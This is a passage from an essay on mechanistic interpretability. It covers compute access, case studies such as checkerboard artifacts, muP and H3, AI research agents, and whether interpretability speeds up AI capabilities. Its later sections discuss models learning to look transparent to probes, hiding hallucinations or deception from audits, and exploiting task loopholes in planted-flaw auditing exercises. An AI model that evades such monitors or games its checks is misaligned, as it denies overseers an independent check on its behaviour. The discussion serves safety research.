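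General-purpose computing is also available. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 teams of researchers and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. But sharing machines doesn't ensure equal use. From 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive US universities accounted for about 71% of the users of national computing resources and about three-quarters of the computing time.

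Some of this may reflect how many researchers those universities employ. Allen and Taufer point out that applying also takes time and skilled staff, which poorer institutions have less of. Free software may help a lecturer with a heavy teaching load more than a grant of computing time would. TransformerLens, for example, lets her record and alter a small language model's activity with a few lines of code, and the website Neuronpedia lets her browse features others have already extracted.

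### How big does the model have to be?

By 2021, when 80,000 Hours introduced Anthropic as a laboratory focused on large models and safety, Olah himself had come to think that work on the largest models was necessary. The largest circuit he had carefully understood was millions of times smaller than such models, and he called this the main downside of his approach. He was optimistic that recurring patterns would help, since researchers who recognise a pattern can describe many neurons at once. He also thought people might be willing to put a great deal of work into auditing a model if the stakes were high enough.

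Newer models are worth studying partly because they can contain features that older ones lack. Olah described neurons in CLIP that were far more abstract than those in the image classifiers he had studied, such as InceptionV1. One responded to the colour yellow, to the written word "yellow" and to words for yellow things, such as "lemon" and "banana". Another responded to Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and writing.

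But CLIP, whose versions had hundreds of millions of parameters, was small enough to fit on an ordinary GPU. It differed from the older classifiers mainly because it had learned from images and captions together. The discovery therefore supports studying new kinds of model more than studying only the biggest. A group with modest hardware could have made the same discovery once OpenAI published the weights.

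For many questions a small model is enough. To test whether a new method can recover a circuit, researchers are better off using a small model whose circuit they already know than a large one that nobody understands. Tigges and colleagues found that mechanisms stay much the same as models grow, which is encouraging, but they studied models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 350 times larger. And if only a larger model can do a task, researchers can't learn how it does so by studying a small one, which has no mechanism for that task.

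Olah suggested a way to get from small models to large ones. Researchers have found that a language model's loss *L* falls predictably as its number of parameters *N* grows, roughly as

log *L* = *a* − *b* log *N*

where *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line, so measurements on small models can predict the loss of one that nobody has trained yet. Olah wondered whether some safety properties might follow similar lines. If they did, researchers could learn about the largest models from a series of cheaper ones, and Pythia's matched sizes would be very useful. He offered this as a hope, though, and somebody with access to large models would have to check that the line stayed straight.

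### An advantage, or only a way to take part?

Olah's argument shows that small groups can do interpretability, but it is their best choice only if it suits them better than other research that needs little compute. Suppose that in a year a company team could make 100 units of progress on model-building or produce ten explanations, while a university group could make one unit of progress or produce five explanations. The company is better at both, but it gives up ten units of model-building for each explanation, while the university gives up only a fifth of a unit. The university therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in explaining models, so it should do that and leave building them to the company.

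The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on which other kinds of research are considered. If the university group could prove as many theorems as the company, theory would suit it even better than interpretability. The group could also build a dataset, adapt an existing model or test how models behave when people use them. Diaz-Rodriguez's case for small, sharp experiments also applies to most of these.

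In a survey of academics by Khandelwal and colleagues, 70 to 80% used GPUs for adapting models, running them or training small ones, while 57% used them to analyse models. Hao and colleagues compared papers by stage of development, method and subject, and found that only those on the first, general stage of training used significantly more GPUs. Most research on large models therefore needs fairly little compute, including work other than interpretability.

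Small groups also don't seem to need to work on interpretability to get noticed. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading language-research conferences. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the 20% with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90% of the total GPU capability each year but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times the GPU capability was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points higher among papers on the same topic from the same year.

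This probably understates the advantage of having more GPUs. Comparing papers within a topic leaves out any benefit from being able to choose a popular, expensive topic such as AI agents. Groups that couldn't afford the experiments reviewers wanted may never have had papers accepted at these conferences. Chen and colleagues could measure the power of the hardware but not how long anyone used it. Even so, if compute were essential for influence, we would expect a much closer link between the two.

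Small groups can compete more easily in interpretability than in model-building. When an experiment on an open-weight model of moderate size fits on one machine, a company's extra GPUs add little, and a careful student may notice something a larger team missed. Universities are also freer to publish unwelcome findings about a company's models. Besiroglu and colleagues want public computing programmes to prioritise interpretability, safety and other work that companies may neglect. But some companies now have their own interpretability teams, with more compute and access to closed weights, so an outsider who competes with them on the newest models is at a serious disadvantage.

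There are other ways to make research fairer to small groups. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that competitions and conferences should consider a method's technical innovation and resource use as well as its score. A group with four GPUs could then get credit for matching a compute-intensive model with fewer resources, without having to explain how either model works.

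## Can understanding compete with trial and error as a way to build better models?

Most machine-learning researchers want to build better models, and many will take up interpretability only if it helps them do that. In 2018 Olah asked researchers he respected at leading groups what would make them care about it. Almost all wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. Olah chose whom to ask and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence about the whole field, though it is what we would expect from people who are paid to make models work. He concluded that interpretability research would speed up a lot once it could offer such steps, but that it would then also start to add to capabilities.

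### How much a researcher learns from one experiment

Olah expected interpretability to improve models because an ordinary experiment gives a researcher only one or two bits of feedback on whether a change helped. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is more likely, the average is lower. When a share *p* of changes improve the model, the average information per trial is

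−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

If one change in ten helps, this comes to about 0.47 bits. Singling out one change from 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

Researchers know how far the loss moved and can break a score down by type of example, but they don't learn which part of the network is responsible for a weakness. Olah hoped that looking inside the network would show them.

Looking inside saves work only if it narrows down what to try. Suppose exactly one of *N* possible changes would fix a weakness. A researcher who tries them in random order needs (*N* + 1)/2 trials on average. If she first studies the model and picks *n* changes to try before the rest, and the right one is among them with probability *q*, she saves on average

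(*qN* − *n*) / 2 trials

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 possible changes to try, and a diagnosis gives her a shortlist of ten with an even chance of containing the right one. Trying those ten first saves her 245 trials on average, while a random shortlist would save none. The diagnosis is worth up to $24,500 if each trial costs $100, but at most $245 if each costs $1. These figures are only an illustration, since real changes interact and more than one may help, but a diagnosis will generally be worth less when trials are cheap.

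Olah's idea of adding curvature neurons to InceptionV1 was never tested, and someone else's more or less random changes did much better. But the comparison was uneven, because Olah's idea addressed one ability, while someone making random changes could keep any that raised overall accuracy.

### The alchemy dispute

Researchers had already argued in public about how much they needed to understand. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht, who later led the ImageNet re-test, won a prize for an influential old paper at the conference now called NeurIPS. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that the field relied on tricks that worked but nobody could properly explain. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post on the dispute, notes that alchemists apparently made many useful discoveries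 too, and compares alchemy to cryptography before it had a modern theory.

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them. Telescopes came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple problems and turn to complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. He said the field had neglected neural networks for ten years or more because they came with no guarantee that training would succeed, and he compared this neglect to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

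The history of neural networks supports LeCun on this last point, and is a good reason not to reject a method just because nobody can explain it. His engineering examples support him less, because engineers went on to use the theories. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, use the aeroplane to argue for theory, much as Biderman and colleagues do.

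In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi accepted the use of unexplained, "alchemical" methods, agreeing that they were important and sped researchers up. He thought the real problem was teaching. Experts like LeCun had developed good intuitions by running huge numbers of experiments, but newcomers saw only whole models that worked as if by magic. Rahimi wanted the experts to pass on what they knew through simple experiments and simple theorems.

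In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments more than mathematics, and complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. One of their examples shows how trial and error can keep a field using the same algorithms. Practitioners adjust their models until the usual training algorithms can fit them. A new algorithm that reduces training error faster may then do worse on test data, because people chose the models to suit the old ones. Someone who only compares scores will reject the new algorithm without finding out whether it would work better with other models.

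They also had to correct their own evidence. Rahimi had described a model that stopped training properly after a small change in how the software rounded numbers, and they had presented this as a mystery of deep learning. A colleague traced it to an ordinary bug. The change had rounded one setting from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, made a stronger case against designing models by understanding them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge. Chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Search and learning won at Go about 20 years later, and statistical models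 beat hand-written linguistic rules in speech recognition. In each case, adding human knowledge helped at first and then held researchers back, because computers kept getting cheaper.

Sutton was writing about knowledge of chess, speech or vision that researchers had built into their programs. Knowing how a trained network works is different, and knowing how to train a larger one may help researchers use more computation, as he recommended. But his objection does apply to Olah's curvature example. Adding neurons because people think a model needs to represent curved surfaces better builds in a human idea about vision, and a bigger network might learn the same thing without help. Sutton also thought that the contents of minds were irredeemably complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. If that is true of trained networks, diagnosing them will often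 take more work than trying something else.

### A pattern in the pictures

Olah thought the best example so far of this approach improving a model was some of his own work. Networks that generated images often left a faint checkerboard pattern, most noticeably in strong colours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the pattern to deconvolution, an operation many of these networks used to enlarge a small image.

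In deconvolution, each point in the small image contributes to a square patch in the large one, and neighbouring patches can overlap. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, every second pixel along a row is covered by two patches and the rest by one. The same thing happens down the columns, so some pixels are covered by four patches and others by only one. The overlap is uneven whenever the width of the patches isn't a multiple of the distance between their starting points.

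A network could in theory learn weights that cancel the pattern, but in practice the pattern was hard to cancel completely. It was worse with strong colours because a network can produce the average colour by adding the same value everywhere, while bright red needs a larger contribution from deconvolution.

Odena and colleagues replaced deconvolution with two steps. The network first enlarged the image by copying the nearest pixel, then applied an ordinary convolution, which combines each pixel with its neighbours. When they made this change in every layer, the pattern disappeared. Keeping deconvolution in the last layer left a fine pattern, and keeping it in the last two added a coarser one. They saw the same patterns in images from networks with random weights, so training couldn't have been the cause.

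Their explanation also led them to a problem in training. Training a network that takes images as input means working backwards through its layers, which also involves deconvolution. In some of their experiments, a second network scored the generated images, and its first layer moved across them two pixels at a time. This alone produced a strong pattern in the images, which became very mild when the layer moved one pixel at a time.

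The repair was easy to copy, and other researchers confirmed that it could avoid the pattern. But it didn't settle how to design such networks, and they kept proposing other ways to enlarge images. A researcher comparing scores might never have looked for the repair. Olah found it striking that it was less about raising a benchmark score than about getting models to do what people intended.

But the three researchers found the cause by counting overlaps and looking at pictures, without needing to work out what any trained neuron computed. In Byrnes's terms, this was knowledge of why a method works, so it gives little support to Olah's hope that knowledge of trained models will lead to better methods.

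### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Theory has helped more directly with tuning hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best learning rate usually changes with the size of the network, so researchers can't simply tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. A developer who spends millions of dollars on one training run also can't afford to repeat it with 50 learning rates.

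Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain the problem with a very simple network. It has two layers, *U* and *V*, with *n* weights each, and turns an input *x* into the output *V*ᵀ*Ux*. After one training step with a learning rate of 1, the output is

(*V*ᵀ*U* + θ*U*ᵀ*U* + θ*V*ᵀ*V* + θ²*U*ᵀ*V*) *x*

where θ is a number that depends on the training example and the error. In the usual set-up the weights in *U* start with an average square of 1, so *U*ᵀ*U*, the sum of *n* squares, is about *n*. The second term is therefore about 256θ in a network with a width of 256 and 8,192θ in one with a width of 8,192. A step that suits the narrow network is far too big for the wide one. If the researcher divides the learning rate for *V* by *n*, the term stays at about θ whatever the width.

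Real networks have more kinds of layers, and Yang and colleagues worked out how the starting weights and learning rate of each kind should change with width. They call this recipe the Maximal Update Parametrization. In one test, they trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across these widths with the usual recipe, but stayed about the same with theirs.

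They then tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the main training run. For BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters, they tuned a model with 13 million and again beat the published results. The tuning took about as much compute in total as training BERT-large once. The original developers may have tuned their models poorly, but the purpose of the method was to find better settings with little compute.

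The method doesn't cover settings such as dropout and weight decay, which researchers use to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may not be enough when someone adapts a model to a small dataset. They had theoretical support for using it when a model's width changes, but their only evidence for changes in depth or training time came from experiments on transformers, the design behind most language models.

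Simon and colleagues call this work highly successful and describe later research that extended the theory to depth. They add that the theory describes networks as they become infinitely wide, so it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Several groups have since found evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as it gets wider and largely determine the best settings.

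This is also knowledge of methods, and a researcher who uses it still has to find good settings for the small model by trial and error. In the earlier example, the researcher would still have 1,000 changes to try, but each trial would take much less compute.

### From induction heads to H3

The third case did start with research on what trained models compute. Transformers compare each token with every earlier one, a process called attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this growth by carrying a running summary from one token to the next, but they had done worse than transformers on language.

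Interpretability researchers had found that transformers contain induction heads, which look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Olsson and colleagues argued that this ability accounts for most of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input text. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to find out what state space models lacked.

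Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model had to recall which letter had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In associative recall, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then had to supply the number paired with a given letter. Existing state space models did badly on the first task and made too many mistakes on the second. They concluded that these models had trouble both remembering what came after a particular event and comparing tokens at different positions in a sequence.

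They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. One part keeps a short record of recent tokens, and another can hold information for the rest of the sequence. The layer also multiplies signals together, which works like a gate. For example, if the sequence contains the pair "a 3", the short record shows that "a" came just before the 3, so a gate opens and the long-term part stores the 3. When "a" appears again, a second gate opens and the layer outputs the 3.

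The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two tasks, and the results for larger models trained on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
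| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

H3 reduced the gap between the transformer and the best earlier state space model from 3.4 points to 0.4. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, since Fu and colleagues identified two missing abilities, added them and got a much better language model. But the tasks don't explain everything, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks but better on web text.

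A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point lower than the transformer. But Gated State Spaces, an older design, reached 19.8 with two attention layers. A researcher who knew nothing about induction heads could therefore have got four-fifths of the improvement over the transformer by adding attention to the older design. The H3 hybrids also had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size at up to 2.7 billion parameters. To train models that large, Fu and colleagues had to write a faster algorithm based on how GPUs move data, which had nothing to do with interpretability.

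Dao and Albert Gu, who also studies state space models, introduced a newer one, Mamba, in 2023. The weakness that H3 addressed seems to have persisted in some form. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites *Repeat after me: Transformers are better than state space models at copying* (2024).

H3 is better evidence for Olah's view than his own example is, because researchers used their understanding of how one kind of model works to design another. They also used that understanding to build two small benchmarks that tested for particular abilities, which is a use Olah hadn't described. But all three cases are published successes. We can't tell from these cases how often a diagnosis is right, because we don't know how many others failed to produce a better model.

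### A theory of training

Simon and colleagues think such successes will become more common because a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They expect it to describe training through averages and other summary statistics, much as physicists describe a gas without following every molecule. They also want it to make numerical predictions that experiments can prove wrong. They expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to help each other, and compare the first to physics and the second to biology.

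One of their examples concerns the learning rate, η. Suppose the loss has the shape of a valley with curvature λ, and the model is a distance *z* from the bottom. One step of training changes this distance to

(1 − ηλ) *z*

If the curvature λ is larger than 2/η, the model overshoots the bottom of the valley by more each time. With η at 0.1, this happens when the curvature is above 20. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the steepest curvature usually rises to about 2/η and stays there, because the growing swings push the model towards flatter ground. The simple calculation assumes a simpler valley and leaves out this effect, so it suggests that training should fail if the curvature goes any higher. Researchers can now predict the path of training quite closely when networks train on all the data at once.

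Developers usually train models differently, though, using small batches of data and more complicated algorithms. Simon and colleagues say that theorists have not yet fully extended the result to these methods. Developers routinely measure how fast the loss falls as a model grows, but no one can reliably predict this from a realistic dataset and the network's design. Simon and colleagues argue strongly for theory, but they admit that researchers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

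### From architecture search to research agents

Trial and error has meanwhile become much easier to automate. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reported that for Olah the main question was whether deliberate design could beat approaches such as neural architecture search. Olah called architecture search and ordinary trial and error "formidable competitors", and thought deliberate design needed a lot of progress before it could seriously compete. Architecture search mostly chose among network layouts that people had defined in advance, but today's AI agents can read papers, rewrite training code and decide what to try next.

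These agents are already good at improving a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to algorithms, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. In Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small transformer to reduce its loss or train it more efficiently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents search for faster ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and reported that the agents beat the human baseline.

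Much of this evidence, including Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI Builds Itself*, comes from organisations that build or sell such systems. In July OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing the release doesn't mention this.

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also answer research questions that have no score to improve. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about using a tabular prediction model to detect when new data differ from the data it was given. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question,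 with $3,000 for running the model and further credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agent, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

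But the research was poor. The original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the human researchers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

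The second paper is especially relevant because it involved looking inside a model. The agent tested a few signals from the network's internals, found that they didn't help and concluded that no internal signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference "a huge leap". A researcher trying to explain a model has to judge all the time how much can be concluded from such results, which a program that keeps whatever raises a score doesn't have to do.

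Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. In a run on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways using OpenAI's own agent software, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Stronger models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, two newer Anthropic models.

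### What cheap search does to the value of understanding

If agents make each trial 100 times cheaper, a diagnosis that replaces 245 trials saves one hundredth as much. For small models whose quality can be measured reliably, this probably makes understanding less useful to people who only want better results, because an agent that can test 1,000 training recipes overnight can find one that works without an explanation of why it does.

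Even a perfect agent can't make it cheap to train the largest models, so developers have to test changes on small models and hope that the ones that work still help at full size. Yang and colleagues' theory is valuable because it explains how to make certain settings carry over from small models to large ones. As agents find more changes that improve small models, developers will have a greater need to know which of them to trust on large ones.

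Search also depends on a score that measures the right thing. Agents trying to improve a benchmark would have no reason to remove a checkerboard pattern that the benchmark didn't penalise. Trying so many variants worsens the winner's curse, in which the best score is partly due to luck. Fresh test data would expose an inflated score, but someone would still have to work out why a real improvement worked before predicting where else it would help.

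Agents could also reduce the work needed to understand models. Interpretability involves a lot of engineering, which the agents handled well, so a researcher could choose the question and judge the evidence while agents ran the experiments. If somebody found a reliable way to score explanations automatically, agents could search for explanations as they now search for ways to speed up training. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and found many of the same faults as the human experts. Since neither paper was good, we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one.

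For now, judging which explanation the evidence supports seems harder to automate than running the experiments. How much this will matter to AI companies depends on how they make progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work on leading models needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a well-defined score. If most of it is improving a score, companies could keep building better models for a long time without knowing why they work.

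## Would the shift speed up AI capabilities, and is that a reason against it?

If companies can keep improving their models without knowing why they work, interpretability may have little effect on the pace of AI. But if deliberate design succeeds as Olah hoped, it could speed up AI, which worries some of the people who most want to understand these systems. Someone who knows why a model works has a better idea of how to build a stronger one. If she publishes an explanation to make AI safer, other researchers may use it to build dangerous systems sooner, before anyone can control them.

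Olah accepted this drawback because he expected the benefits to outweigh it. Hubinger describes Olah's reasoning as a bet in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

### Olah's bet

The shift would speed up AI capabilities if deliberate design can beat automated search. But researchers would then also switch to methods that require them to understand their models, which Olah expected to help a great deal with safety. If deliberate design can't beat automated search, the shift won't speed up capabilities or bring that safety benefit, but researchers can still use interpretability to audit models.

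Let *p* be the chance that deliberate design wins, *B* the benefit of better-understood models, *H* the harm from acceleration and *A* the value of auditing, which Olah expected to get either way. The expected value of the research is

*A* + *p*(*B* − *H*)

Suppose *B* is 6 and *H* is 4, in the same unit. The second term is then worth 0.2 if deliberate design has a 10% chance of winning and 1.8 if it has a 90% chance. If we swap *B* and *H*, the term is worth −0.2 and −1.8. A higher chance of success moves the term further from zero, but its sign depends only on whether the benefit is larger than the harm. So we can't object to this part of the bet on the grounds that deliberate design will probably work, or defend it on the grounds that deliberate design probably won't.

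Auditing complicates this. If *A* is 1, *B* is 4 and *H* is 6, the total is 1 − 2*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 50%. Someone who thinks acceleration would do more harm than good could therefore still support interpretability if she expects it to fail as a way of building models. Olah didn't make this argument, and it would be an awkward way to recruit people to deliberate design.

Nobody knows how large *B* and *H* are, so we can't settle the question with the formula, but we can use it to see what the critics disagree with. Several think Olah left out a possible outcome.

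### Knowing enough to build but not to control

One commenter on Hubinger's post worried that "some understanding here may be more dangerous than no understanding". Researchers might learn enough about a model to remove whatever is holding it back, but not enough to tell whether the stronger version will deceive them. The field would then have shifted to deliberate design without getting the benefit Olah expected from it.

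If *q* is the chance that a successful method of deliberate design also brings enough understanding for safety, the second term becomes

*p*(*qB* − *H*)

With *B* at 6 and *H* at 4, this is positive only if *q* is above two-thirds. The chance of success still doesn't affect the sign, but the benefit now has to be much larger than the harm unless success nearly always brings safety.

A stronger version of the worry is that opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, while moderately well-understood ones could produce it without being safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that opaque AI methods were already quite powerful, so they could probably produce it too. He argued that interpretability adds paths to AGI that are easier to make safe. If one of them is also the fastest, even developers who care only about speed will take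 it, which he considered a good outcome.

This is a good answer if the new approach to developing AI is safer than the one developers would otherwise have taken. It has to be safer by enough to make up for faster progress, which leaves less time for every other kind of safety research.

Another commenter distrusted the objection because it was so indirect. In most of science and engineering, people build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work, so better understanding should make AI more likely to do what people want. Expecting the opposite means assuming that the field is about to enter a range of understanding where researchers can build powerful systems but not safe ones. If that range exists, the commenter added, researchers might do best to get through it as fast as possible, or to work in secret until they know how to build safe systems.

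It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when an argument has more steps, but the number of steps doesn't determine whether the dangerous range exists. To design H3, a better language model, Fu and colleagues needed to know only that state space models lacked two abilities, which is far less than anyone would need to know to predict everything H3 might do.

### Explanations that help the search

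Another commenter pointed out that deliberate design and trial and error could help each other, rather than compete as they do in Olah's two outcomes. Suppose some researchers produce good explanations of today's best models. Others, who mostly experiment, use these explanations to rule out many unpromising designs and search the rest more quickly. They end up with a stronger model that nobody quite understands. The field then moves on to new models, although the explanations have improved our understanding of the old ones.

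In this outcome, capabilities speed up even though deliberate design hasn't won. If it happens with probability *r* and does a net harm *h*, the expected value is

*A* + *p*(*B* − *H*) − *rh*

The probabilities now affect the sign of the last two terms combined. With *B* at 6, *H* at 4, a 30% chance of faster search and a harm of 1, they sum to −0.1 if deliberate design has a 10% chance of winning, but +0.7 if it has a 50% chance. An advocate can therefore no longer argue that interpretability will do no harm if it fails to compete with search.

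This seems more likely now than in 2019, because AI agents can read a paper and test many variations on its idea. In the 2023 post *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered a similar case, in which an advance in interpretability might lead to models that are both more efficient and easier to understand. They thought others would probably soon modify these models by trial and error in ways that made them harder to understand again.

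If Byrnes is right that studying trained models mainly helps safety, the field could partly avoid speeding up capabilities by rewarding that work and giving no extra encouragement to theories of training.

But knowledge of trained models can also lead to new designs, as it did with H3. Hobbhahn and Chan sort the risks by how general a finding is. Foundational insights carry the most risk because they can change how everyone designs or trains models. Techniques for detecting something inside a model are less risky, and finding one more circuit adds very little risk.

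### Which comes first

Olah also expected interpretability to bring significant benefits before it sped up capabilities, because deliberate design was so far behind trial and error. He thought it had already done so. He said he would be a bit more cautious if he saw interpretability speeding up capabilities at its current stage.

That gives us something to watch for, but there may be a less encouraging reason for the lack of acceleration so far. Hobbhahn and Chan think better tools will probably help safety and capabilities in proportion, because both depend on how much the tools reveal. If so, interpretability hasn't made models much stronger because it isn't yet good enough to help much with either. One contributor to their post thought that ensuring a language model is safe might require understanding it well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Someone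 who could do that would probably also see how to build much better models.

The order matters more if powerful AI is close. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wanted a check, something like an MRI scan for AI, that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to know nothing about how they worked.

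These dates make the race look worse than Amodei meant, because the first is a period in which he was confident of success and the second is the earliest he thought powerful AI might come. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, but that goal was still far off. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of the features at most.

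His view of the race suggests that research helps if it brings reliable auditing forward by more time than it brings powerful AI forward. An advance that brings reliable auditing forward by a year and powerful AI forward by three months leaves nine more months to use the audits. Hardly anyone can estimate either number for a real paper, but the comparison shows why some acceleration might be acceptable, and why a slower field isn't safer if the slowdown falls mainly on interpretability.

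Amodei says little about whether interpretability research would speed up capabilities. He wrote that accelerating this research had few meaningful downsides, but he also said Anthropic would try to use it to gain a commercial advantage, and urged competitors who disliked this to invest more in it themselves. He mostly meant an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, which is different from building stronger models. But the extra revenue could still help fund stronger models.

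### Will auditing still work?

Olah bet that auditing would be useful whatever happened to deliberate design. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then a teacher of AI safety courses, doubted that it would help much. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argued that almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability would probably be easier without it. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only levels seven and eight would offer some protection against a deceptive model. Segerie thought the field had reached level two.

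Segerie also thought interpretability would help capabilities more than safety, because developers have clear measures of performance but not of safety. One of his examples was the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional answer from its middle layers. Engineers had used a very similar method to speed up models, and he knew of no comparable use for catching deception. A low *A* and a high *H* would make the bet a bad one. He suggested that many people working on interpretability should do something else, such as technical work for AI regulation.

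Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed. He thought it was a mistake to demand a list of uses in advance, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that the worry about dual use applies to any technique for building AI that does what people want, so if it rules out interpretability, it also rules out most safety research at AI companies.

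Reviewing his own post about a year and a half later, Segerie wrote that he had probably been wrong about the harm, and that interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities yet. He also softened his claim that detecting deception was out of reach, though he noted that the first major evidence of deception had come from testing how models behaved. Amodei describes a modest success for auditing, in which one group at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other groups tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The others presumably succeeded without the tools, so the exercise is better evidence that the tools can help than that auditors need them.

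The benefit to auditing is also uncertain, because developers can make interpretability tools less reliable by using them to guide training. Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden test set. If developers train a model to look good to the tools, training may conceal its problems from them, and the tools can no longer provide an independent check. Even if developers only inspect the model between changes to its training, they gradually leak information about the test into the model. He therefore thinks they should be very hesitant to train important models directly on what interpretability reveals, and should limit how often they consult it during one training run.

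Deliberate design, as Olah described it, involves this cycle of looking inside a model and changing it. He also hoped to use interpretability to reward a model for reaching its answer in the right way, though Hubinger noted that the model might only learn to look transparent. Relying on these methods may weaken the audits that were supposed to protect developers in either outcome.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is trying to solve this problem. In 2026 it described "intentional design", in which developers work out what a piece of training data would teach a model and then change what it learns. The company acknowledges that just blocking the direction in which a model represents a concept will eventually fail if the model needs that concept to fit the data, because it will learn another way to represent it.

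Its first demonstration, discussed on the podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop*, aims to reduce hallucinations, the false statements language models make up. Goodfire trained a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise them. It then used the probe to steer the model as it answered and to reward it during further training. Two Goodfire researchers, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, agreed that a model might learn to hallucinate without the probe detecting it. They called their techniques immature and said developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet, but argued that AI was advancing so quickly that every approach should be explored.

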